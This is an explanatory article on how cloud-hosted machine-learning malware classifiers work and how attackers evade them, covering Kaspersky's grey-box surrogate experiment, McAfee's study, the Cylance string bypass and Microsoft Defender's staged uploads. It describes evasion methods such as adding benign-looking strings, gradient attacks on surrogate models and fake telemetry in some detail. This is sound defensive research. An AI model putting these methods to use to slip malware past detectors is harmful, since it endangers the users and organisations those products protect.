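# Defending cloud-hosted malware classifiers against evasion

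## How does a cloud-hosted malware classifier work, and what does evading it mean?

Malware is software designed to do harm, such as stealing banking passwords or encrypting a company's files for ransom. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts extract from known malware. Signatures are little help against programs no analyst has seen, so security vendors added machine learning. A malware classifier is a model that learns from large collections of harmful and harmless files, then scores new files by how closely they resemble the harmful ones. A cloud-hosted classifier runs on the vendor's servers and returns its verdict to the customer's machine over the internet.

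In an evasion attack, an attacker alters a malicious file so that it still works but the classifier labels it harmless. How hard this is depends partly on the model and partly on which components of the system run on a computer that the attacker can inspect.

### One file, from the customer's machine to a verdict

In February 2018 Microsoft published a detailed account of how Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, dealt with a new wave of Emotet, a family of banking malware. The first target, at 12:46 a.m. on 3 February, was a Windows 7 machine in North Carolina.

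Defender first checked the file with a small model on the machine. It ran the file in an emulator, a simulated computer inside the antivirus program, and fed the resulting sequence of processor instructions to a set of 20 decision trees, which rated the file as probably malicious. Defender then turned the file into features, which are numbers a model can read. These covered what the file did under emulation, its size, its number of sections (the blocks that make up a Windows program), its entropy (how random its bytes look) and several kinds of hash, or fingerprint. At first, Defender sent only these features to the cloud.

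About 30 larger models scored the description there in parallel, some using millions of features. Further classifiers combined the results with reputation data and lists of known harmless files, and the service replied within a fraction of a second. At least nine of the models had classified the file as malware, so Defender blocked it. Less than a minute after the first encounter, Defender also uploaded a copy of the file itself. Neural networks analysed its full content and its behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated machine where a suspicious program can run safely, and identified it as Emotet. Microsoft picked this case because it went well, and one blocked outbreak doesn't show how many malicious files Defender misses.

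The order of events still holds, although the count of 30 models is eight years old. Microsoft's current documentation describes local checks first, then a query with metadata if those checks are inconclusive, then a request for the file if the metadata is also inconclusive. By default, Defender uploads file types that rarely contain personal data, such as programs, without asking the user. An administrator can switch uploads off, which leaves the cloud service with only metadata. The models behind each step have become more specialised, and Microsoft now lists separate groups for analysing metadata, whole files and sandbox behaviour. The metadata group includes monotonic classifiers, whose malware score can never fall when a feature value rises.

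Because cloud analysis takes time, Defender lets some files open while it is still running and blocks others until the verdict arrives. According to Microsoft's *What is a cloud security scan?*, it blocks unfamiliar apps, programs, scripts and macros from the internet. The block lasts 10 seconds by default, and an administrator can extend it to 60. A slower analysis may finish too late to protect the first customer but still protect later ones. In the Bad Rabbit ransomware outbreak, protection began 14 minutes after the first encounter, according to Microsoft's 2018 account.

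Other vendors disclose less. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders can only partly infer how commercial products work, and reconstructs a typical one as three stages, from fastest to slowest. Signature matching takes hundredths of a second. Static analysis, in which a model reads the file without running it, takes fractions of a second. Dynamic analysis, which runs the file and watches what it does, often takes several seconds, and most files should never reach this stage.

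### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A file's feature vector is the list of numbers that feature extraction produces for it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset describing more than 3.2 million files. Its vector for a Windows program has 2,568 entries, which include the file's size and entropy, a count of each byte value, fields from the file's headers, details of its digital signature, matches against 76 strings or text patterns, and 88 entries for errors and warnings from parsing the file.

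An invented miniature shows how a vector becomes a verdict. Suppose the vector has three entries, the size in kilobytes, the number of sections and the entropy, and that some file yields (420, 6, 7.4). The model turns this into a score of 0.83. The vendor has set a threshold of 0.80, the score above which it calls a file malicious, so the product blocks the file. To see how good that threshold is, the vendor tries it on 1,000 files known to be malicious and 1,000 known to be harmless, and then tries a stricter one:

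| Threshold | Malicious files flagged | Detection rate | Harmless files flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 930 of 1,000 | 93% | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% |

The detection rate is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. For example, a file that scores 0.83 is flagged at a threshold of 0.80 but passes at 0.95. A higher threshold also makes evasion easier. An attacker whose malware scores 0.97 has to lower that score by 0.17 to get under a threshold of 0.80, but by only 0.02 to get under 0.95.

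Real detectors face the same trade-off between catching malware and avoiding false alarms. Joyce and colleagues trained a standard classifier built from decision trees, and it detected 94.48% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, tested a neural network resembling its product model at a far stricter limit of one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, and it caught about 60%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and files, but a vendor that must avoid blocking its customers' legitimate software has to accept a detection rate nearer the second. Administrators of Defender can choose a blocking level, up to one that blocks every unknown program, and Microsoft's *Specify the cloud protection level* warns that the high levels increase the chance of false positives.

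A product with several stages may need two thresholds. If the static model can only block a file or pass it on, every harmless file goes to the slow sandbox. Ponte and colleagues therefore let the static model clear files as well. With a margin of 0.01, for example, the model treats a file scoring 0.01 or less as harmless and one scoring 0.99 or more as malicious, and sends only the files in between to dynamic analysis. This saves a great deal of computing, but it also gives attackers a new target, because a file that scores at or below the lower threshold never runs in the sandbox.

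Some malware is also harder to detect than average detection rates suggest. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, initially detected. On the ordinary test files, the classifier rated a randomly chosen harmless file as more likely to be malware than a randomly chosen malicious one about 0.3% of the time. When the malicious file came from the hard set, this happened about 4.6% of the time. That set includes both deliberately altered files and files that were simply new, so the result measures how much harder undetected malware is to classify in general, not the effect of evasion attacks alone.

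### Where the parts run, and what the attacker knows

*On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) treats the feature extractor and the model as separate components, and a vendor can place each on the customer's machine or on its own servers. Kaspersky distinguishes three arrangements and matches each to a kind of attacker.

| Where the parts run | What an attacker can obtain | Kind of attacker |
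|---|---|---|
| Features and model on the customer's machine | Both, by taking the antivirus program apart | White-box |
| Features on the machine, model in the cloud | The extraction code, and verdicts on any file | Grey-box |
| Features and model in the cloud | Verdicts on any file | Black-box |

According to Kaspersky, the middle arrangement is typical in the industry. Large models need more memory and processing power than a customer's machine can spare, so the model runs in the cloud. Uploading every file is impractical because of legal restrictions and the volume of traffic, so features are extracted on the customer's machine.

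The arrangements in the table correspond only roughly to types of attacker. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, but no antivirus program ships with its training data. Ponte and colleagues model an attacker who has extracted the static model from the customer's machine but has to guess the thresholds the vendor uses with it. A product can also belong in more than one row of the table. Defender belongs in all three, with small models on the machine, metadata models in the cloud, and further cloud models that read the whole file. The same attacker can be white-box towards the first group, grey-box towards the second and black-box towards the third.

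An attacker who cannot get hold of the model has two options. In a query attack, the attacker submits a file to the real detector, changes it based on the response and resubmits it. Some detectors return a score, which shows whether a change helped, while others return only a verdict, which is much less informative. NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though that figure is for machine-learning models in general, not antivirus products. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or borrows a surrogate model that imitates the vendor's, builds a file that evades the surrogate and uses it on the real detector. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

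The main security argument for the cloud is stronger against query attacks than against transfer attacks. Microsoft pointed out in 2018 that attackers can test a model on their own machine without the vendor knowing, but to test a cloud model they have to contact the vendor's service, which can react. Research by He and colleagues adds that every query costs the attacker money and raises the chance of discovery. Ponte and colleagues left query attacks on the full system out of their experiments because a single file could take several seconds. In a transfer attack, the trial and error happens on a surrogate model, out of the vendor's sight. The vendor may see only the scans that the attacker used to label training files, or nothing until the finished file arrives. Knowing which features the vendor's model uses helps the attacker build a good surrogate, and when Kaspersky tried this on its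 own network, the attack did about as well as one with full knowledge of the model.

It is less clear how often criminals go to such trouble. Ponte and colleagues describe packing and obfuscation, which disguise a program's code without reference to any particular model, as widely used. NIST's examples of attacks aimed at a malware model are demonstrations by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild. NIST also cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which 100 of 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain turned out to be adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. A vendor should probably expect crude attempts far more often than sophisticated ones, though sophisticated attempts that succeed may never be recorded.

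### Why altered malware is not like an altered photograph

Much of the theory of evasion comes from image recognition, where researchers found that changes to a photograph's pixels too small for a person to notice can make a model misclassify it. Malware differs from photographs in several ways, so a defence designed for photographs can address the wrong problem.

Malware altered to evade a classifier must still run and do its harm. Changing a few bytes can make a program crash, whereas a photograph remains usable after a few pixels change. The alteration need not be small, though. Image researchers cap its size so that the picture looks the same to a person, but nobody inspects a program's bytes before opening it, and a file that has doubled in size is just as dangerous if it still works. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the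 Problem Space*, therefore consider such caps less relevant to real malware. A guarantee that a classifier withstands every change below a certain size is less useful for malware than for photographs.

Kaspersky observes that adding text to a program is easy but removing it is hard, because the program may depend on what is already there. The same is true of much of a program's other content, whereas images have no such asymmetry. An attacker is therefore more likely to add harmless-looking content than to remove signs of malice, and this can fool a model that treats such content as evidence that a program is safe. Monotonic classifiers are one defense against this tactic.

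The last difference, between changing a feature vector and changing a real file, affects how far one can trust the experiments. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real files the problem space and the set of feature vectors the feature space. A feature mapping φ takes a file *z* to its vector *x*, so that φ(*z*) = *x*. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ such that the classifier labels *x* + δ harmless. This is arithmetic, and it is often easy with access to the model. A problem-space attack has to produce an actual file *z′* whose vector φ(*z′*) is labeled harmless.

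An attacker can write altered numbers back into a photograph's pixels, but usually can't turn a program's altered feature vector back into a file. Many different files can share one vector, and some vectors match no file. For instance, byte counts must add up to the length of the data they describe, so raising one count and changing nothing else produces a vector that no file could have. Edits to a real file also change more than the intended feature. Inserting a block of data to shift one number also changes the file's size, entropy and byte counts. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features, and some of them may push the classifier's score back up.

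Researchers still use four conditions to define a realistic attack, and *REPLICANT* (2026) adopts all four. The attacker must be able to make the changes with the means available. The altered file must keep its original behaviour. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The changes must also survive any cleaning the vendor does before the model reads the file, such as removing code that never runs. Checking that the file keeps its original behaviour is difficult because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. Researchers instead run both through a set of tests and accept the altered one if it passes.

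Some malware may have no variants that meet these conditions. *Phantomware* (2026) proves that if a detector flags every working variant of a malicious file, no attack method can succeed with that file, however clever its search. The proof is correct but of limited use, because a detector that flags every file also meets the condition, and the proof doesn't show how often a usable detector does. Only experiments can show whether evasive versions exist for a given product.

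Studies disagree about how hard it is to alter malware so that it evades a classifier and still runs. Working with 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded a well-known classifier and a hardened version of it, taking only minutes per app on average. *DroidBreaker* (2026), a later study of attacks on Android detectors, found that keeping an altered app working remains difficult and that earlier studies had not fully tested for it. If so, some published evasion rates overstate the danger because they include files that would have fooled the detector but failed to run. Feature-space results need even more care, since a defence that stops altered feature vectors may be stopping vectors that match no file anyone could build.

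## What can an attacker do with knowledge of the features alone?

In 2021 Kaspersky attacked one of its own malware classifiers twice, first with full knowledge of the model and then knowing only its features. The second, grey-box attack worked about as often as the first. If the result holds for other products, a vendor gains little by hiding the model while customers still have the feature extractor.

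MITRE, a US research organisation that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates the work to 23 June 2021. Kaspersky has had more than five years since then to change its models, so the work's numbers don't measure its current product.

### The network Kaspersky attacked

Kaspersky ran the attack on a simple neural network that it built for the purpose and described as similar to its product model. The network judges Windows programs without running them. Kaspersky trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious, and gave it four groups of features:

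- fields from the file's header, such as its size and the number of functions it imports
- the number and sizes of its sections
- statistics on the raw data in those sections, such as entropy and byte counts
- the strings found anywhere in the file

Programs contain far too many different strings for each to have its own entry in the feature vector. Kaspersky packs them into a Bloom filter, a fixed-length row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions convert each string into positions in the row, and the extractor sets the bits at those positions to 1. If one string sets bits 2 and 7 and another sets bits 7 and 9, a file with both strings has 1s at positions 2, 7 and 9. Adding a string never resets a bit to 0, so an attacker who only adds content can change these features only from 0 to 1.

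Kaspersky used a strict threshold, with one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files and a detection rate of about 60%. Its evasion rates count only files that the network detected before the attack, since the rest didn't need to be changed to evade it. A looser threshold might have produced lower evasion rates, because a strict one makes evasion easier.

### What full knowledge of the model achieved

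In the white-box test, the attack used the network's gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each feature would change the score. To keep the altered files realistic, Kaspersky let the attack add sections and strings but not change anything already in the file. Sizes had to stay within a reasonable range, and the byte counts for a new section had to add up to its length.

| What the attack changed | Detected files that then evaded the network |
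|---|---|
| All the features it was free to change | about 89% |
| Strings only | 80% |
| Statistics of added sections only | about 73% |
| One averaged section, identical for every file | 17% |
| Averaged sections, one for each cluster of similar ones | 25–30% |

Out of every 100 malicious files, then, the network would flag about 60 before the attack and about 7 after it.

The string result is the most informative. Certain bits in the Bloom filter lowered the score of many different files, and when Kaspersky traced them back to strings, it found text that often appears in harmless programs. The network had correctly learned to associate this text with harmless software, but an attacker can copy it into a malicious file without removing anything. The method also found strings that pushed harmless files towards a malicious verdict.

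Kaspersky also looked for a "universal" section, a single block of data that would disguise any malicious file. Such a block would be especially dangerous because criminals could share it and use it without understanding the model. Kaspersky averaged all the sections that the attack had produced, but this removed only 17% of detections. Sorting the sections into clusters and averaging each cluster raised the figure to between 25% and 30%. These results may understate the risk, because Kaspersky called its averaging naive and applied it to section statistics, although its own results suggest that strings would be a better candidate for a disguise that works on many files.

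### The same attack without the model

For the grey-box test, the team ignored the network's internals and used only the feature extractor. It collected a large set of malicious and harmless files that the network had not trained on, and labelled them once with full scans by the antivirus product and once with the network's verdicts alone. It then trained several surrogate models on these files, whose layers differed in number and size from the original's, ran the attack on the surrogates, and tested the results on the original network.

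The grey-box attack's evasion rate was similar to that of the white-box attack, and slightly higher in Kaspersky's plotted comparison. The grey-box attack needed more steps to reach it, but this is a small drawback for the attacker because the extra steps run on the surrogate, where the vendor cannot see them.

The test favoured the attacker in several ways. The surrogates closely resembled the target because Kaspersky's staff knew the original design and varied it, whereas an outsider would have to guess. An outsider could also learn only from the full product's verdicts, which are an imperfect guide to the network because it caught only about 60% of the malware that the full product detected. Kaspersky doesn't say how many files it scanned for labels, so it is hard to judge whether a vendor would have noticed an outsider doing the same.

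The larger limitation is that Kaspersky changed feature values, not files. Its rules excluded many impossible vectors but did not guarantee that someone could build a working program to match each remaining one. For strings, the attack switched on one bit at a time, though a real string switches on several. Kaspersky reported that this shortcut made almost no difference to the attack. But adding real text would also change other features, and the article gives no results for finished files, so it does not show whether the score would stay low.

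The target was also one model among many in Kaspersky's products, which combine static and dynamic analysis, hand-written rules, cloud statistics and human analysts. The company argued that fooling one model would not be enough to get malware past the product. That is plausible, but Kaspersky reported no test of it. In its early attempts to protect the network itself, distillation and added noise failed, while a check using dropout caught some altered samples but also raised false alarms.

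### Why an attack on one model works on another

Changes computed for one network can fool a different one because the attack moves the input in a direction that lowers the first network's score, and the same direction often lowers the score of another model trained for the same task.

Let *f*(*x*) be the target's score for a feature vector *x*, and *g*(*x*) the surrogate's. For a small change δ, the target's new score is approximately

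*f*(*x* + δ) ≈ *f*(*x*) + ∇*f*(*x*) · δ

where ∇*f*(*x*) is the gradient of the target's score. An attacker who knows *f* moves straight against this gradient, and a step of length ε lowers the score by about ε‖∇*f*(*x*)‖. An attacker who knows only *g* moves against the surrogate's gradient instead. The same step then lowers the target's score by about

ε‖∇*f*(*x*)‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the surrogate is as good as the original. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the step achieves nothing. At 0.8, each step does 80% of the work, so the attacker has to go about a quarter further. Kaspersky's finding that the grey-box attack succeeded but needed more steps is what one would expect from gradients that are close but not identical.

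*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measured this on images of handwritten digits. The more closely two models' gradients aligned, the more similar the changes computed for each model were. The size of the target's gradient also mattered. Simpler models tended to need larger changes than complex ones before they made a mistake. The formula holds only for small changes, and an attacker who adds whole sections to a program may go well beyond that range. It is therefore more useful for explaining why attacks tend to transfer than for predicting how often they will transfer between malware classifiers.

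The gradients of different models line up because the models learn from similar evidence. If some kinds of text are much more common in harmless programs than in malware, any accurate model that reads strings is likely to learn this difference, however many layers it has. Changing the architecture but not the features or the task therefore leaves much of the weakness in place.

An attacker who knows the features but not the model loses some of the attack's effectiveness. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a neural network as the surrogate for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and has no useful gradient. At most, the forest misclassified 52.9% of the altered samples. That figure probably overstates the attack's effect, since the forest already misclassified about 12% of unaltered samples. The test was also small, with 1,195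 samples and 30 features, and it changed only feature values.

A crude single-step attack did better against the forest than a ten-step attack, which reached 45.2%. Alevcan and colleagues think the ten-step attack overfitted to the surrogate. They may be right, but its changes were also about 21% smaller overall, which could account for part of the gap. Either way, a vendor that tests only with the attack that does best against a surrogate could underestimate the danger to the real model.

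*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of Google's Magika classifier, also found that attacks transferred between different architectures, but notably less often than between models with the same architecture. For Android malware, *REPLICANT* compared reusing finished samples from a surrogate with reusing a learned strategy for altering new ones, across 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target. The strategy succeeded 82% more often in relative terms, but it has to query the real detector, so it gives up some of the secrecy that makes transfer attacks attractive. These results suggest that Kaspersky's near-perfect transfer is towards the upper end of what an attacker can expect, and that the close resemblance between its surrogates and its target helped.

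### How exact the knowledge has to be

Kaspersky's attacker had the exact feature extractor. A study from McAfee, another antivirus company, tested an attacker who knew less. In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019) attacked a proprietary neural network that scored programs by the Windows functions they called. Each of its 491 features reflected how often a particular function appeared in a log of the program's activity. The attack started from 28,874 malicious samples and could add calls but not remove any.

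With full access to the model, adding 12 features cut the detection rate to 9.9%. With a surrogate that used the exact 491 features, adding only two cut it to 14.7%. In a third test, the attacker knew which functions the network used as inputs but not how McAfee turned the counts into feature values, and the surrogate recorded only whether each call was present. The altered samples fooled this surrogate, but the real network still detected 69.5% of them.

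Huang and colleagues give transfer rates of 85% and 30% for the two grey-box attacks, but these are the shares of altered samples that the network missed, and it would have missed some of them even without the alterations. On a smaller set of unaltered malware, the network detected 88.3%. Relative to that baseline, the attack with exact features lowered detection by about 74 percentage points, and the attack with only the feature names lowered it by about 19.

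This suggests that vendors could weaken a transfer attack by hiding the details of feature extraction, even when the attacker knows roughly what the model takes as input, but relying on this would be a bad idea.

 

A surrogate that records only whether a call is present can't represent repetition, which affected the real network's output. In a live test, a security researcher added copies of one harmless call to a program's source code. One copy lowered the network's confidence that the program was malicious from 98.43% to 88.88%, and eight lowered it to 0%. An attacker who guessed that the network counted calls might therefore do much better than the third test suggests.

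A weakness of the two-feature result is that Huang and colleagues trained their surrogate on 57,170 samples McAfee supplied from its own training data, which a real attacker would not have. Kaspersky avoided this problem by collecting new files. McAfee's network wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless samples, thousands of times Kaspersky's rate, so the two studies' evasion rates aren't directly comparable.

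Huang and colleagues also found that the altered samples stayed close to the original malware and far from the harmless samples. The attack had moved them into a region where the network gave wrong answers, probably because few training samples lay there. Retraining on some of the altered samples raised detection of altered malware from 30.4% to 93.1%. Reducing the 491 features to 19 combined ones did nearly as well, at 91.3%, but the network then wrongly flagged about a third of harmless samples.

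### An attack on a product by outsiders

Both companies tested their own models. In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, fooled CylancePROTECT, which they had no part in building. The product kept its neural network on the customer's machine, so this was closer to a white-box attack. The researchers found that the model depended heavily on strings and was strongly biased in favour of one computer game. They changed the verdict on malicious files by adding a fixed selection of strings, without rewriting the malware.

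SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The analysis, the bypass and the write-up took about a week. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. Cylance disputed the word "universal", but even its own figure is well above what Kaspersky's averaged sections achieved. The difference may be partly due to unusual design choices Cylance had made so that its model could recognise trusted software.

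Cylance announced a fix three days after the researchers published. The fix added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published strings but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It also warned that others could probably recover usable features from other vendors' products in the same way. That warning applies to any product that extracts features on the customer's machine, even if the model is elsewhere. The centre based its view partly on attacks on image recognition and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would hinder attackers. In Kaspersky's later experiment, the attack succeeded under rules meant to respect that structure,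 which is partial evidence that it doesn't.

### How MITRE records the Kaspersky case

MITRE lists the Kaspersky work in its ATLAS catalogue as case study AML.CS0014, "Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks". It classifies both this case and the Cylance one as exercises, its label for demonstrations by researchers, rather than as incidents. The Kaspersky entry divides the work into nine steps, and its conclusion is that knowledge of the features is enough for an attack.

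MITRE's ATLAS entry goes beyond Kaspersky's article on one important point. MITRE writes that the researchers tested adversarial malware files against the target antimalware solution, and that a real adversary could use such files to infect systems undetected. Kaspersky's article describes altered feature values tested against a single network, and it argues that the product's other layers would still catch the malware. Kaspersky's account is the safer guide to what happened, because someone who read only the ATLAS entry could conclude that working malware had passed the whole product.

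ATLAS includes a case in which researchers used a surrogate against a live commercial service. In 2019, a team at Silent Break Security built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to get malicious emails past the real one. This shows that the approach can work outside the laboratory, but it is little guide to how often it would work for malware, because rewording an email is much easier than altering a program that must still run.

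MITRE recommends that developers make surrogates harder to build by disclosing less about their models and training data, limiting queries and returning less detailed results. But keeping technical details out of public documents does little to protect a vendor whose feature extractor is already on every customer's machine.

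## Does moving feature extraction to the vendor's servers help?

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes a defence that addresses the weakness Kaspersky found. Entry AML.M0017, "AI Model Distribution Methods", advises developers to consider running models in the cloud, where attackers have less access to them, and to "consider computing features in the cloud to prevent gray-box attacks". MITRE last revised the entry in December 2025.

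"Prevent" is too strong, because moving the extractor takes away the attacker's exact copy of it but leaves other ways to build a surrogate model. MITRE's advice also goes further than its cross-references, which link AML.M0017 to white-box attacks, model theft and tampering with the copy of the model inside an application, but not to surrogate models or query attacks. Kaspersky considered the all-cloud arrangement the hardest to attack but didn't test it, so its work doesn't show how much protection the move would add.

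### What the attacker loses

When the vendor's servers extract the features, the customer's machine only has to send the file. An attacker who reverse-engineers the antivirus program can no longer learn from it which strings the cloud model uses or how the extractor turns them into numbers. In the McAfee experiment, the attack did far less damage when the attacker had to guess such details, although a more careful guess might have done better.

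Extracting features on the server also prevents attackers from submitting invented feature vectors. A server that receives only a vector can't easily tell whether it describes a real file, so an attacker who imitates the antivirus software could collect verdicts on invented vectors without building programs to match. If the server extracts the features, every query needs an actual file, and the attacker again has to work out how to turn altered feature values into a working program.

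*Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018) describes fake traffic that attackers sent to Microsoft to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate, which identifies a program's publisher. The attack first showed up as an unusually large share of traffic that Microsoft's models could not classify. The attackers had guessed some of the main features, including time, traffic and the certificate. Microsoft added models that used additional features, and it filtered the fake traffic out of its training data. According to the talk's abstract on InfoconDB, attackers who sent fake telemetry were trying to make the classifier learn that certain malware was harmless. This is poisoning, which corrupts what a model learns, rather than evasion of a finished model.

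Uploading whole files would have only partly solved the problem. A server can measure a file's size and entropy, but it can't determine from the file where the customer downloaded it or which program launched it. Microsoft lists both as examples of the metadata Defender sends, along with network connections, system changes and the machine's location. The customer's machine has to report this metadata wherever the model runs, and a fake machine can send false metadata about a genuine file.

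Vendors could instead leave the extractor on the customer's machine and require evidence of what software the machine is running. Microsoft (2026) recommends this check, called attestation, for AI systems on customers' hardware before the provider trusts a machine with model weights, keys or data. In an antivirus product, attestation could help the server reject reports from a fake client. It would do less to keep the extractor secret, because attackers can own machines that pass the check and study them.

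### What the attacker keeps

Moving feature extraction to the vendor's servers doesn't affect the attacker's ability to scan files with the product and use the verdicts to label training data for a surrogate model. Limits on repeated scans can make this harder.

The features are also fairly easy to guess. The format of Windows programs is public, and EMBER2024 supplies a list of 2,568 features. Vendors also disclose a good deal about their models. Parikh and colleagues showed a table of nine Defender models with the learning algorithm and approximate number of features for each. The counts ranged from about 500 for a model based on fuzzy hashes (fingerprints that stay similar when a file changes slightly) to more than 16 million for one that combined static, dynamic and contextual features. An attacker could use such a table as a starting point, though it is far less useful than the extraction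 code.

A surrogate may not need the vendor's features. It can learn its own from a file's raw bytes, and these may reflect the same differences between harmless programs and malware. The surrogate will probably match the vendor's classifier less closely than if it used the real extractor, so attacks should transfer less often, but some could still succeed.

Products also keep small models on the customer's machine, and those models need a local feature extractor. If the vendor reuses most of that code in the cloud, moving extraction there hides very little from attackers. The vendor gains much from the move only if the cloud models use features that the local ones don't.

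### What whole files cost to send

Parikh and colleagues put queries to Microsoft's service at about 2.3 billion a day in 2018. If each query came with a one-megabyte file, an invented but modest average, the service would receive 2.3 petabytes a day. If each came instead with a vector of 2,568 four-byte numbers, which takes up about 10 kilobytes, the total would be about 23 terabytes, a hundredth as much. The real difference would be smaller because many customers have the same files, and the server doesn't need another copy of a file whose hash it already has. New files, which matter most, would still have to be sent in full.

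Vendors limit the size of files they accept for cloud analysis. ESET, a Slovak antivirus company, lets its products submit files of up to 64 megabytes. Palo Alto Networks' *File Handling and Analysis in Advanced WildFire* lists a limit of 300 megabytes, and larger files skip the service's reputation-based scanning. Files over a vendor's limit can be checked only by methods that don't require an upload.

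Delay is a harder problem, because the customer is waiting to open the file. Microsoft Defender holds a suspicious file for at most a minute and lets it run when the time is up. A US defence configuration guide requires administrators to extend the wait so that the cloud has enough time to reach a proper verdict (STIG Viewer, *Microsoft Defender AV must enable extended cloud check*, 2026).

Some kinds of analysis take longer than a minute. ESET typically needs up to five minutes for a file that its business service has never seen. Its mail product waits for the result, but its products for ordinary computers and servers don't unless the administrator turns on *Proactive protection*, which can either let the file run during the analysis or block it until the result arrives. In the home version, ESET also sets a maximum wait, after which the product unblocks the file even if the analysis hasn't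 finished.

Network products work similarly. Under the settings in Cisco's *File and malware inspection performance and storage options*, a file passes if the cloud hasn't responded within a time limit of up to 30 seconds. Cisco recommends the default limit so that a failed connection doesn't block traffic. These choices are reasonable for a business that has to keep working, but a slow or unreachable cloud then gives no protection when the file opens.

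Privacy rules restrict uploads further. By default, Defender asks the user before sending a file that is likely to contain personal data. For macros in Word documents to be uploaded too, an administrator has to choose the option that sends everything. Microsoft says this option is safer because so many attacks begin with phishing. The US defence guide instead has administrators send only the "safe" file types, according to STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must be configured to only send safe samples* (2022), though this rule covers only unclassified systems. An older home version of ESET's product also held back documents and PDFs with active content by default. Documents are therefore poorly suited to extraction on the server, although attackers often use them to deliver malware.

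Microsoft tries to limit the harm from uploads by treating every sample as customer data and following each organisation's choices about where to store it and for how long. These safeguards apply only after a file has been uploaded, so they may not satisfy a customer whose rules forbid sending files outside the organisation.

Customers without a connection get no cloud verdict. The *Malware Protection Test* (2026) by AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory, shows how much the effect of this varies between products. In March 2026 the laboratory scanned 10,000 malicious files with 20 home products, once offline and once online, and then ran any files the scans had missed.

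| Product | Detected offline | Detected online |
|---|---|---|
| ESET | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% |
| Quick Heal | 70.4% | 88.3% |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% |
| Average of 20 products | 91.2% | 96.8% |

In AV-Comparatives' test, Defender missed 1,080 files offline and 190 online. The difference comes from all its cloud services, including reputation data and signatures, so it doesn't show how much a cloud classifier alone helps. AV-Comparatives also removed some files that every product had detected, which makes all the detection rates lower than they would be on ordinary malware. In the online test, it then ran the missed files, and the products stopped an average of 99.79% of the full set. It didn't report an equivalent figure for machines that stay offline.

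All these products keep some detection on the customer's machine. If a vendor moved every extractor and model to the cloud, offline customers would have only signatures and hand-written rules, so they would probably lose more detection than the table shows. False alarms can also rise offline, because the product can't check the vendor's list of known harmless files.

### Sending a description first

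Most of these drawbacks shrink if the product uploads only the files it is unsure about. Defender does this after first sending the cloud a small description of the file. Microsoft said in 2017 that even the description was needed only in "relatively rare cases", and that the cloud could respond to it within milliseconds.

Microsoft's account of the Bad Rabbit ransomware shows the whole sequence, including a failure. At 11:17 a.m. on 24 October 2017, a Defender user in St Petersburg downloaded what looked like an update for Flash, a browser add-on. The local scan flagged the file as suspicious, so Defender sent a description of it to Microsoft's cloud service. Several cloud models also rated it suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block. The service then had Defender lock the file, upload it and wait.

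Within a few seconds, a neural network analyzed the uploaded file and estimated an 81.6% probability that it was malware. By default, the service blocked only files scored at 90% or higher, to avoid blocking legitimate software, so it let the file run and the ransomware infected the machine.

Meanwhile, the service ran its own copy of the file in a sandbox and recorded the changes the file made to the system. A second network combined this behaviour with the static features and gave the file a score of 90.7%, barely over the threshold. At 11:31, 14 minutes after the first encounter, a tenth customer downloaded the file in Ukraine and Defender blocked it. Defender had not blocked it for the first nine customers, who were in Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Bulgaria. From then on, the service could recognise the file by its hash and needed no further uploads.

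Extracting features on the server did not protect the first victim. The network had the complete file within seconds, but its score was still below the blocking threshold, and the decisive evidence came from running the file. Microsoft acknowledged that a lower threshold would have worked, and customers who accept more false alarms can choose one. Nothing in the account suggests that the attackers designed the file to fool Defender's models, so the case is evidence about delay and thresholds rather than resistance to evasion.

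Staged upload has a more serious weakness against a deliberate attacker. The product uploads files that look doubtful, but a successful evasion attack produces a file that looks harmless. If the early checks classify that file as harmless with enough confidence, the product never uploads it, and the stronger models in the cloud never examine it.

Let *b* be the share of malicious files that the early checks block, *u* the share they upload, and *d* the share of uploaded files that the later models catch. Total detection is

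*b* + *ud*

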